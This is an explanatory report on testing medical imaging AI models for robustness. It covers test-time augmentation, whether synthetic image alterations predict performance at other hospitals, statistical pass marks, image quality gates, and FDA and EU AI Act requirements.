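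Averaging helped less in other studies. It did not raise the AUROC of Young and colleagues' melanoma models. *A deep learning approach for automated scoring of the Rey–Osterrieth complex figure* (Langer, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried it on a memory test in which patients copy a complicated drawing and later reproduce it from memory. The networks scored 18 elements of each drawing, for up to 36 points in total. For one network, training on altered drawings lowered the mean squared error from 3.56 to 3.37, and averaging over altered copies lowered it further to 3.32. The average size of the error fell from 1.16 points to 1.15, a change too small for a clinician to notice. Neither method helped a second network, which predicted the points in a different way.

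### How averaging turns right answers wrong

Averaging predictions can change many more answers than the net gain in accuracy suggests. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2021) counted the answers that averaging corrected and those it spoilt, using everyday photographs and pictures of flowers rather than medical images. Their standard set had 30 copies of each picture, made from two flips, five crops and three zoom levels. Averaging almost always raised accuracy overall. But for ResNet-18 on the everyday photographs, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong afterwards. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, which implies very roughly that averaging corrected 3 or 4 answers in every 100 and spoilt 2.

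Averaging spoilt some correct answers because the alterations had removed the evidence that distinguished one class from another. Many crops of bougainvillea flowers left out their small white centre, so averaging often made correct answers wrong. Roses gained the most, because their petals have a distinctive texture that appears in almost any crop. Zooming in caused confusion between leatherback turtles and terrapins, which differ in size. Crops also made small or off-centre objects more prominent, so a palace could be labelled as a dome.

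The same can happen in medicine. If a diagnosis depends on the irregular border of a mole, predictions on copies that crop out the border are based on the wrong evidence. The same is true of zoomed copies if the diagnosis depends on the size of the heart. Averaging may then improve the detection of one disease and worsen that of another, so a developer should count, separately for each diagnosis, how many answers averaging corrects and how many it makes wrong.

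Shanmugam and colleagues propose giving each alteration a weight learnt from labelled images, or a separate weight for each combination of alteration and class. On the flower pictures, one small network scored 90.3% on single images, 90.5% with a plain average and 92.6% with learnt weights. On the everyday photographs, the learning procedure gave the copies with 10% zoom no weight, and learnt weights did little or no better than a plain average. Separate weights for each class work best with few classes and many labelled examples. Medical tasks often have few classes, but labelled examples are usually scarce.

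### Eleven falls in twelve

The strongest published evidence against averaging comes from the preprint by Medeiros, from April 2026, whose largest loss an earlier section mentioned. It combines four models with three collections of small medical images. The alterations were flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, slight crops, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The table shows accuracy on the original images, then the accuracy of the average over 50 altered copies:

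| Model | Bowel tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Two-layer network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 pairs, by up to 31.6 percentage points, and rose slightly in the other. Only eight of the falls were clear. The other three were 0.6 points or less, and the smallest was a difference of about two of 2,005 skin images.

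The abstract says that the loss gets worse with more copies, but the paper's text and numbers show the opposite for the convolutional networks. On bowel tissue, the small convolutional network lost 37.0 points with one altered copy and 28.6 with 50. On blood cells, ResNet-18 lost 21.1 points with one copy and 10.0 with 50. More copies also helped ResNet-18 on bowel tissue, but they never made up for leaving out the original image.

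This fits the formula b² + σ²/N. Averaging cancelled the errors that differed between copies and left those that the copies shared. Medeiros similarly interprets the curves as a sign of systematic error.

He attributes much of that error to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. Altered images shift those values, so the recorded averages no longer fit. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression and the two-layer network don't use it and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. With the original image and ten altered copies, updating the averages to suit the altered images reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3 but worsened the results on bowel tissue.

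The low resolution probably matters more. In a picture 28 pixels wide, the texture that distinguishes one tissue from another may be a pixel or two across, so the blending that follows a rotation or a crop can erase it. Medeiros expects averaging to be safer at higher resolution. He also trained the models from random weights on unaltered images, whereas developers of medical models usually train on altered ones. That difference alone doesn't explain the losses, since Wang and colleagues' networks gained from combined copies even when trained only on unaltered scans. Repeating the experiment with larger pictures, and then with altered training images, would show how much each factor contributes. Until someone does, the preprint is good evidence that averaging can do serious harm, but we can't reliably infer from it how often that would happen in a hospital.

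Two of its smaller findings are useful in practice. First, including the original image among the copies reduced the small convolutional network's loss on bowel tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6 when there was only one altered copy. The benefit shrank with ten or more altered copies, because the original then counts for at most one vote in eleven. A developer could avoid this by giving the original a fixed share of the vote, such as half. Second, the kind of alteration mattered. For ResNet-18 on blood cells, averaging over 25 copies gave 90.1% with changes in brightness, contrast and blur, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both kinds together.

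The result with a single copy, which is itself a robustness test, would have shown the problem, because a network that is right on 87% of tissue images but only about 44% of their altered copies has little to gain from averaging over more of those copies. A developer considering averaging should therefore run the robustness test first, one transformation at a time. Averaging is most promising where the score on single copies stays close to the score on unaltered images but individual answers change, because the errors then differ from copy to copy. Where the score falls sharply, training on that alteration is the better remedy.

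## Whether the test predicts performance at other hospitals

A model may keep its score on darker, noisier and slightly blurred copies of one hospital's images and still do worse at another hospital, where the images really are darker, noisier or blurrier. We can expect it to keep its score there only if the alterations resemble the real differences between the hospitals' images and those differences are the main reason models do worse elsewhere, and neither can be taken for granted.

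### What altered copies leave unchanged

An altered copy shows the same patient, with the same disease and the same reference label. At another hospital, all of these are different.

A model can score lower at another hospital simply because the patients there have a different mix of disease stages. Scarring of the liver, or fibrosis, develops in stages, and a model can separate severe scarring from none more easily than it can separate neighbouring stages. AUROC therefore depends on how many cases are borderline, though not on how common the disease is. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (2026) compared 11 AI methods on MRI scans from familiar and unfamiliar sources. The median AUROC was 19.6 points lower on the unfamiliar ones. Adjusting the familiar patients to have the same mix of stages as the unfamiliar ones explained a median of 6.0 points of the drop and left 13.7. Altering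 the familiar scans doesn't change the mix of stages, so it could at best reproduce some of the remaining 13.7 points.

Specialists also draw outlines differently. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using scans from four centres and outlines by seven people. They split each change in Dice score into a part due to scanning and a part due to labelling. Labelling mattered more when the person drawing the outlines changed, and accounted for 7.4% on average. Scanning mattered more when the imaging centre changed, and accounted for 6.5%. Both figures varied widely, with standard deviations of about 9%. A model can therefore score several points lower at a new hospital just because specialists there draw the edges of lesions differently.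 *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that software extracted many of the labels in public chest X-ray collections from written reports, and that these labels are imperfect.

Models can also rely on cues that the alterations don't remove, such as the surgical ink on skin photographs. Some cues differ between hospitals. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, a model can use these cues to guess who has it, and those guesses will be unreliable at other hospitals.

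Microscope slides carry similar signatures, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models, large networks trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. All ten strongly encoded the hospital of origin. When they mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the slides of both types came from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of nine of the ten models were enough to identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. Changing a slide's colours to imitate another laboratory's stain might reveal this dependence, but rotating the slide or adding noise to it probably would not.

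### Simulated weather and real weather

Researchers outside medicine have compared artificial alterations with real ones more directly. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took networks trained to label street scenes and tested them on pictures with 15 artificial corruptions, then on real pictures taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. Across the networks, the average score on the artificially corrupted pictures had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on the real pictures.

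Individual results varied widely around the average. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), although the two look different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), and changes in brightness predicted performance at night even less well (0.27). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did (0.68). An alteration's name, or its resemblance to a real condition, is therefore a poor guide to what it predicts.

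The figure of 0.76 also compares scores rather than drops in score. A better network tends to score higher on every set of pictures, so some correlation would appear even if robustness to artificial corruptions were unrelated to robustness to real ones. To avoid this, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) subtracts the score predicted from a network's clean accuracy and compares what is left. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites experiments in which the usual artificial corruptions did not predict robustness to natural changes, but finds that some selections of corruptions predict it much better than others.

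### The same patient on a different scanner

The most relevant medical study, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), compares changes in score to test whether generated images predict real losses better than simple alterations do. The generated images are counterfactuals, which show how a patient's film would have looked if it had come from a different scanner or if the patient's recorded sex had been different.

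They trained three kinds of network (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16), each with three random seeds. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect pneumonia. Each network learnt from films of one scanner manufacturer or one sex, and the researchers then measured its score on three sets of images:

1. real films from the other manufacturer or sex
2. generated films that imitate this change
3. the familiar test films after a simple alteration: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur, each at one fixed strength.

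The researchers also trained networks on one combination of scanner and sex and tested them on the opposite combination. For mammograms, the networks classified breast density into four categories. The researchers trained these networks on images from one scanner model and tested them on images from three others.

They compared the methods using two correlations between the predicted and real change in score. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Kendall's τ measures agreement in ranking, and equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.49 means about 75% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.13 means about 57% are.

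| Real change | Generated images: r | Generated images: τ | Best simple alteration: r | Best simple alteration: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest film, scanner | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Chest film, sex | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| Chest film, both | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | lower |

The simple alterations overestimated robustness in the cases that matter most. When real scores on chest films fell after a change of scanner, every simple alteration predicted too small a fall. On mammograms, they predicted almost no loss, but the real losses were substantial. One likely reason is that the networks were trained with random colour changes and blurring, so they had already learnt to cope with much of the simple test.

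The generated images also had the smallest average error in most comparisons. An exception was the Lorad Selenia mammography scanner, where their average error was 0.007 in AUROC, compared with 0.004 for the best simple alterations. On the Senograph 2000D, another mammography scanner, their error was 0.031, compared with 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple alterations. Since the simple alterations hardly changed the scores, the real loss on the Senograph was probably close to 0.04, and tests on the generated images showed only a small part of it.

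The correlations look more impressive than they are because they pool different changes. In the scanner test on chest films, nine networks were trained on one manufacturer's films and nine on another's. When the scanner changed, scores fell for one group and rose for the other. The 18 networks form 153 pairs, 81 of which compare networks from different groups. A method that ordered those 81 pairs correctly and guessed the other 72 would have an average τ of 81/153, or 0.53, slightly higher than the reported 0.49. So the generated images may have predicted which change of scanner would lower scores, but not which network would perform best after a given change, which a hospital needs to know when choosing a model for its own scanner.

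For sex and for the combined change, the same calculation gives limits of 0.53 and 0.77. The reported values of 0.70 and 0.83 are higher, so the generated images must also have ordered some networks correctly within the groups. Stammel and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the ranking for each change separately.

Pooling also puts the simple alterations at a disadvantage. Adding contrast to the familiar mammograms uses no information about the three new scanners, so it gives each network the same predicted loss for all three and can't rank them. The generator was trained on images from all three. A fairer comparison would use simple alterations whose strengths matched the contrast, sharpness and noise of the new scanner's images. Stammel and colleagues used the same strengths throughout, and acknowledge that the right strength probably differs between alterations, datasets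 and models.

### What the generated images assume

The generator describes each image by internal numbers, the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's sex. To make a counterfactual, it keeps the internal numbers, changes the scanner type, and generates the image again. The result is useful only if the internal numbers capture everything about the patient and if the scanner type affects only how the image looks.

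The chest films give a reason to doubt this. In the familiar test sets, about 6% of films from one manufacturer showed pneumonia, but only 2% of films from the other. The generator was not given the diagnoses, so it could not separate cloudy lungs, a sign of disease, from the first manufacturer's style. Changing a healthy patient's film to that style might therefore add cloudiness, and the label "no pneumonia" could then be wrong. Whether this happened is unknown, and Stammel and colleagues list evaluation by radiologists as future work. They make a similar caveat about sex, since the generated change may include differences in anatomy, in how staff took the film, or in other cues associated with recorded sex.

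Redrawing an image can also change it in ways unrelated to the scanner, for example by smoothing fine detail. A tester can control for this by having the generator redraw each image in the style of its original scanner type. Any drop in performance on these copies comes from the redrawing.

The method also can't predict performance on a new scanner without images from that scanner. Those images don't need diagnoses, which saves time because a hospital can collect a thousand unlabelled films much faster than a radiologist can label them.

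Finally, the real test was narrower than a move to another hospital, because all the chest films came from one collection, and so did all the mammograms. The researchers also selected the real films to match the familiar ones in age and in the share with pneumonia, and matched the mammograms by density. This matching isolated the effect of the image, as intended, but it removed the kind of difference in disease mix that lowered the liver models' performance by about 6 points. The real results are also uncertain because the test sets for the combined change contained only 54 to 83 films with pneumonia.

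### Twelve pathology models

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, measured robustness to alterations and performance on dissimilar images in the same models. They tested twelve pathology foundation models and two older networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on four collections of tissue images. They left each network's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

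They tested eleven alterations, including noise, compression, stain changes, blur and rotation. Their software searched for the most damaging setting within a given limit instead of applying a random amount. With a rotation limit of 10 degrees, for instance, it used the worst angle it could find up to 10 degrees. Their index is the AUROC averaged over increasing limits. It was about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation and other geometric changes. The lowest values are worse than guessing, which is possible because the software chose each alteration to cause an error. These figures therefore describe the worst case within each limit, and performance on ordinary slides should be better.

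For the second measurement, they sorted the images into five groups by similarity, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Compared with ordinary random splits, AUROC was lower by an average of 0.02 on one collection and 0.23 on another. The larger drop is partly because the random splits had put images from the same patients and slides in both the training and test sets.

The two kinds of robustness were only loosely related. Virchow2 and UNI2 did well on both, and the ResNets and the Hibou models did badly on both. But the other two models that ranked highest under alterations, EXAONEPath and Phikon v2, are not among the four that Yajnik and colleagues single out on dissimilar images. That list instead includes two versions of H-Optimus, which did not stand out under alterations. If we take the two lists at face value, they share two names, and two lists of four drawn at random from the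 14 networks would share at least two about 31% of the time. The paper gives no correlation between the two measurements, though Yajnik and colleagues must have the numbers to calculate one.

Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation. The index averages AUROC instead of measuring how much it falls, so a model can score higher simply by being more accurate. The dissimilar groups came from the same collections as the training images, so they only approximate new hospitals. The one link to real hospitals is that Virchow2 was also the only one of the ten models in the study of hospital signatures whose features reflected biology more than the hospital, though only marginally.

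### When the model has practised the test

Developers often train models on the same alterations that the test uses, so a pass may show only that the model learnt those alterations, as with MedMNIST-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar training alterations were to the corruptions in a standard test on everyday photographs. Networks did better the more similar the two were, and significantly worse when the researchers replaced the corruptions with dissimilar ones.

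Vaish and colleagues found the same pattern in their MRI study. Training with nnU-Net's usual alterations helped greatly with the changes they overlap with, such as rotation and contrast, but did not fully overcome ghosting, Rician noise, motion or spike noise.

In the same study, it is possible to check whether gains on altered scans carry over to real scans from elsewhere, because Vaish and colleagues tested several training methods on both. Besides MixUp, which blends whole scans, and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA), which adds wave patterns, an appendix reports on CutMix, which pastes patches of one scan into another. It also adds a third task, outlining the hippocampus in the brain. All the networks below also had nnU-Net's usual alterations in training. The scores are Dice scores, first on altered scans and then on real scans from an external collection:

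| Added to the usual training | Heart: altered | Heart: external | Prostate: altered | Prostate: external | Brain: altered | Brain: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.730 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| MixUp | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| CutMix | 0.799 | 0.883 | 0.718 | 0.772 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| AFA | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.718 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
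| MixUp and AFA | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.732 | 0.830 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

CutMix had the highest external score on all three tasks, but on altered scans it did no better than the usual training. A developer who chose between the methods by testing on altered scans would have rejected it and missed a gain of nearly 0.07 on the prostate task.

The six rows form 15 pairs for each task. Across the three tasks, the altered scans and the external scans ranked the two methods in the same order in 21 pairs and in opposite orders in 19, with ties in the other five, which is no better than chance. The external scores for the heart and brain are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. The prostate scores differ by up to 0.067, but even there the order was the same in only 8 pairs and opposite in 7.

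Still, every method that clearly raised the score on altered scans also raised it on external scans, though the sizes of the gains did not match. AFA alone, for example, raised the heart score by 0.049 on altered scans and by 0.004 on external ones. The test might predict better if it gave less weight to extreme alterations. The average covers all five severity levels, and Vaish and colleagues say that some of the images, such as those with severe motion, have little diagnostic relevance.

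No such test can account for all of the remaining gap. Vaish and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with prostates to differences between patients, such as the sharper boundaries between tissues in younger men. Changing the noise or contrast of an image cannot reproduce these differences.

### Two clinics, two results

A good result on an external test set from only one site can mislead too. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) studied a network that scores scans from 0 to 4 for shrinkage of the inner temporal lobe, a sign used in diagnosing dementia. One neuroradiologist had rated all 3,117 scans, so differences between raters could not affect the comparison. They measured the network's agreement with her by weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. A kappa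 of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two radiologists typically reach 0.6 to 0.8.

After training on 1,568 research scans from standardised scanners, the network scored 0.70 on held-out scans from the same project. It scored 0.67 at one memory clinic and 0.34 at another. Each clinic used a single 3-tesla scanner. A developer who had tested the network only at the first clinic could have concluded that it was ready for use.

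The scans from the second clinic had visibly different contrast between tissues, and the network consistently rated shrinkage there too low. Mårtensson and colleagues then replaced some of the research scans in training with an equal number from other clinics, still including none from the second clinic. Agreement rose to 0.58 at the second clinic and stayed at 0.70 on the research scans. A robustness test with strong contrast changes might have revealed this weakness in advance, but the paper reports no such test on this network. A test for poor image quality might not have revealed it, as *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) found that networks trained on better scans coped relatively well with a collection of lower quality.

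In the same study, twelve people had two scans on each of three scanners in a single day, the MRI equivalent of the repeat photographs of skin lesions. For many of them, the network trained only on research scans gave steadier ratings than the one trained on more varied data, even though it did worse at the clinics. Mårtensson and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but a network can give steady ratings that are all a little too low.

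As with the 2019 technology at the second clinic, performance fell sharply on unfamiliar scans in the 2026 liver study. The study's results also suggest that models transfer poorly even between scanners of the same field strength at the same centre.

### Ten networks and one new camera

Even if one network passes at a hospital, another of the same type may not. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, using the same data and design and varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The ten performed similarly on photographs from the four camera types in the training data. Their AUROCs varied more on a fifth type, and a statistical test that allowed for the smaller number of photographs (287 compared with 3,712) showed that this was unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration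 on each familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine which of many equally good solutions the network will find. The developer cannot tell from the familiar photographs which of the ten will work well with the new camera.

Altered images can also reveal differences between such networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on everyday photographs. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.1 percentage points on clean pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. But a copy that did well under one alteration did not reliably do better under another, and every correlation they calculated was compatible with zero. If resistance to pixelation doesn't predict resistance to a change of contrast, it is unlikely to predict performance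 with a new camera.

A test result applies only to the set of trained weights that was tested, so the hospital should run the test again whenever a supplier retrains the model, even with the same data and settings.

### Why run the test at all

Models are often not tested on external data. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, a review of 117 studies, found that 15 (13%) reported validation on external data or across datasets. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in 18.8% of the studies it selected, and none that tested robustness to noise or distribution shift. Collecting and labelling scans from another hospital requires agreements, time and specialists, whereas a developer can alter existing test images on a computer in perhaps a few days, early enough to change the training.

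The test can also separate the possible causes of a drop in performance, which external data alone can't do. When agreement fell to 0.34 at the second memory clinic, the cause could have been the contrast, the patients or something else. A tester could alter the research scans to match the clinic's contrast and run the network again. If agreement fell to about 0.4, contrast would explain most of the loss, and the developer would know what to add to the training. If it stayed near 0.7, the developer would look next at the patients.

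A failure under a realistic alteration is therefore strong evidence that a model is unsafe, because a single cause is enough to make it so. How much the failure matters depends on how often the problem occurs. Suppose a model detects 90% of melanomas in ordinary photographs but 60% in dark ones, and 10% of a clinic's photographs are dark. If nothing else changes, the expected sensitivity is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, or 87%. At a clinic where half the photographs are dark, it is 75%. A failure justifies fixing the model, rejecting dark photographs, or keeping the model away from clinics that produce many of them. But the tester can't use it to forecast the overall score at a new hospital, which may have easier patients or a scanner that suits the model better, as happened in one direction with the chest films.

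A pass shows only that the model, with these particular trained weights, can handle the alterations tested, at the strengths tested, on patients like those in the test. If the developer also used those alterations in training, the model may not handle even slightly different ones. A pass is a good reason to move on to the more expensive test on labelled images from several other hospitals, but it can't replace that test.

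## Setting a pass mark and reporting the result

Before running a robustness test, the tester should decide how large a fall in the score is acceptable. Otherwise, a developer who has just measured a fall of 0.034 can easily find reasons why 0.04 would be harmless. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise asks developers to set the criteria for success in advance, and justify them clinically, for studies of AI devices in general.

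### How large a fall to allow

The best limit is the largest fall that would not change a patient's care. In an invented example, a clinic changes treatment when a tumour has grown by at least 20%. A tumour grows from 50 ml to 65 ml, or by 30%. On the first scan, which is clean, the model misses a tenth of the tumour and outlines 45 ml. The second scan is noisy, and the model may miss more:

| Share missed on the second scan | Dice score | Outlined volume | Measured growth |
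|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.947 | 58.5 ml | 30% |
| 15% | 0.919 | 55.3 ml | 23% |
| 20% | 0.889 | 52.0 ml | 16% |

The patient still gets the new treatment if noise lowers the Dice score by about 0.03, but not if it lowers the score by about 0.06. A limit of 0.03 is therefore reasonable for this tumour. It would be too loose for one that had grown by 25%, because the measured growth would be only 18% if the model missed 15% of the tumour. Clinicians have to decide how much growth would be unsafe to overlook. They should also check the limit on real outlines, because two outlines with the same Dice score can have different volumes.

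If no such treatment rule exists, the tester can base the pass mark on how much human readers disagree. Suppose a second specialist outlines the same scans and has a mean Dice score of 0.87 against the reference outlines, while the model scores 0.90 on the unaltered scans. A fall of 0.03 would bring the model down to the second specialist's level. The FDA asks developers to assess how much clinicians vary when their judgements serve as the reference, so the data may be available.

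This method is too lenient when specialists agree poorly. If the second specialist scored 0.75, the model could lose 0.15 and still pass. Specialists also tend to disagree about the edges of a lesion, whereas a model with the same Dice score may have missed a small lesion entirely. When both limits are available, the smaller one is safer.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the tester can set a maximum share of the cancers detected in the original images that the model may miss after an alteration. Checking that a model meets this limit takes many patients. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 2%, the tester needs about 150 melanomas that the model detected in the original photographs, even if it still finds all of them in the altered ones.

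The limit should apply at severities that occur in practice. If 95% of a hospital's scans have noise of 20 HU or less, the model should pass at every level up to 20 HU. The tester can report results at stronger levels without a pass mark. Applying the limit to a weighted average over the levels is less safe, because small falls in performance at the mild levels can hide a large one at 20 HU.

### A worked example

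Suppose the allowed fall in Dice score is 0.03. The tester adds realistic noise to each patient's scan and subtracts the score on the noisy scan from the score on the original. The mean fall is 0.018, and the standard deviation between patients is 0.05.

The mean is below the limit, but another sample of patients would give a different mean. The tester therefore calculates an upper limit for the true mean fall:

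upper limit = mean fall + t × (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of patients, and t comes from a standard table and depends slightly on n. For a one-sided 95% limit, t is about 1.67 for 60 patients and 1.70 for 30. With 60 patients, the upper limit is 0.018 + 1.67 × 0.0065, or about 0.029. This is below 0.03, so the model passes. With 30 patients, it is 0.018 + 1.70 × 0.0091, or about 0.034, so the tester hasn't shown that the fall is acceptable.

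The result for 30 patients doesn't show that the fall is unacceptable either. The corresponding lower limit is about 0.002, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no fall to one slightly larger than the pass mark allows. The right response is to test more patients.

Whether a model passes can also depend on the choice of confidence level. FDA describes two-sided 95% intervals as the usual basis for judging a study's main result, and their upper end is higher than a one-sided 95% limit. With 60 patients, the upper end is about 0.031, so the same model no longer passes. With the same mean and standard deviation, about 70 patients would bring the upper end below 0.03. The tester should therefore write down the type of interval along with the limit.

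Sixty patients is a small sample for this test, even with the one-sided limit. If the true mean fall is 0.018, a model tested on 60 patients has only about a 57% chance of passing, because the measured mean will often be a little higher than the true one. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 110 patients.

The formula assumes one result per patient. If each scan has several noisy copies, the tester can average each patient's results first, or resample by patient, as described earlier.

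### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Papers often report that an alteration caused no significant difference in the score. A significance test asks whether the data are compatible with no fall at all, whereas a pass mark concerns whether the fall could exceed the limit. In the worked example, the two give opposite answers:

| Patients | p-value for any fall | Upper limit of the fall | Result with a limit of 0.03 |
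|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 | 0.034 | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 60 | 0.007 | 0.029 | Pass |

With 30 patients the fall is not significant but may be too large to accept, while with 60 it is significant and small enough to accept. Treating "not significant" as a pass would therefore reward developers for testing fewer patients. With ten patients and the same standard deviation, even a mean fall of 0.03 would not be significant (p = 0.09).

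The same approach works for several alterations. If the model has to pass the test for every alteration, the tester doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a model that exceeds the limit under any one alteration has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But good models fail more often under this rule. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 33% chance of passing them all.

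### A second limit for severe failures

An acceptable mean can hide severe failures in a few patients. Suppose noise makes no difference for 57 patients, but the scores for the other three each fall by 0.25. The mean fall is 0.0125 and its upper limit is about 0.024, so the model passes, although three outlines may be unusable.

A second requirement can prevent this, such as that no more than 5% of patients lose over 0.10. Three patients out of 60 is exactly 5%, but the one-sided upper confidence limit for the true share is about 12%, so the model would not meet this requirement.

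### What to do after a fail

If the model fails only on very noisy scans, the developer can limit its intended use to scanners and settings that produce less noise, and state this in the instructions. This works when staff can tell which scans qualify. An instruction such as "Do not use on noisy scans" doesn't much help a doctor who has no way to measure the noise.

Developers can add an **image quality gate**, software that measures the noise or brightness of each image and rejects those outside the range in which the model passed. The gate needs its own test, because it may discard difficult cases along with bad images. The FDA gives the example of two hypothetical skin apps that use the same diagnostic model. The app with the stricter gate appears more accurate, partly because it excludes good photographs of difficult cases.

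Suppose 100 patients have melanoma and the gate rejects 20 of their photographs. The model finds melanoma in 74 of the remaining 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 92.5%. If it would have missed all 20 rejected cases, its sensitivity without the gate would be 74%. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images together with this worst case. The gate is useful if rejected patients get a second photograph or a doctor's examination, but patients who simply get no result may be no better off. Rejections should also be counted by patient group, since a gate that measures overall brightness may reject more photographs of dark skin.

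If a model fails and the developer retrains it, the developer should test it again. Adding the alteration it failed on to the training will usually raise the score under that alteration, as with MedMNIST-C, so the second test should include other alterations held back from training. The test should also cover every alteration, because retraining can fix one weakness and create another. If the developer used the first results to guide the changes, the second test needs new patients as well.

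If the model fails on darkened photographs, the developer can collect real dark photographs with confirmed diagnoses, train on some of them, and use the rest to test whether the failure also occurs outside the simulation. This takes the longest, but it is the best option if such images are common in the clinic. If they are rare and easy to retake, a gate that rejects them is probably enough.

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

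The four main texts ask developers or authors to consider robustness, but none prescribes specific altered-image tests or sets a numerical limit on the fall in performance.

The FDA text comes closest, recommending that developers assess robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the input data and conditions of use, as appropriate to the risk. It also warns that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, changes in light and random noise, and that this could be common in smartphone apps such as skin lesion analysers. This warning appears in a passage on measuring the same patient repeatedly. FDA lets developers choose which alterations to test and how strong to make them. For the main accuracy result, however, it expects a confidence limit, because it considers a comparison based only on the measured average generally unacceptable.

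FDA also says that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

The guidance is not binding and is still a draft. Finalising it is one of the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

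Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in its robustness provisions. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" as a way to demonstrate compliance. An altered-image test would fit that description, but the list is the institute's interpretation, not part of the law.

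These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. An AI device will count as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which the law firm Taylor Wessing says is the case for the vast majority. The requirements were originally due to apply to such devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to the timetable in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, partly because the technical standards meant to support the Act are not ready.

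The requirements in their present form may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a different part of the Act. According to Simmons & Simmons in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them.

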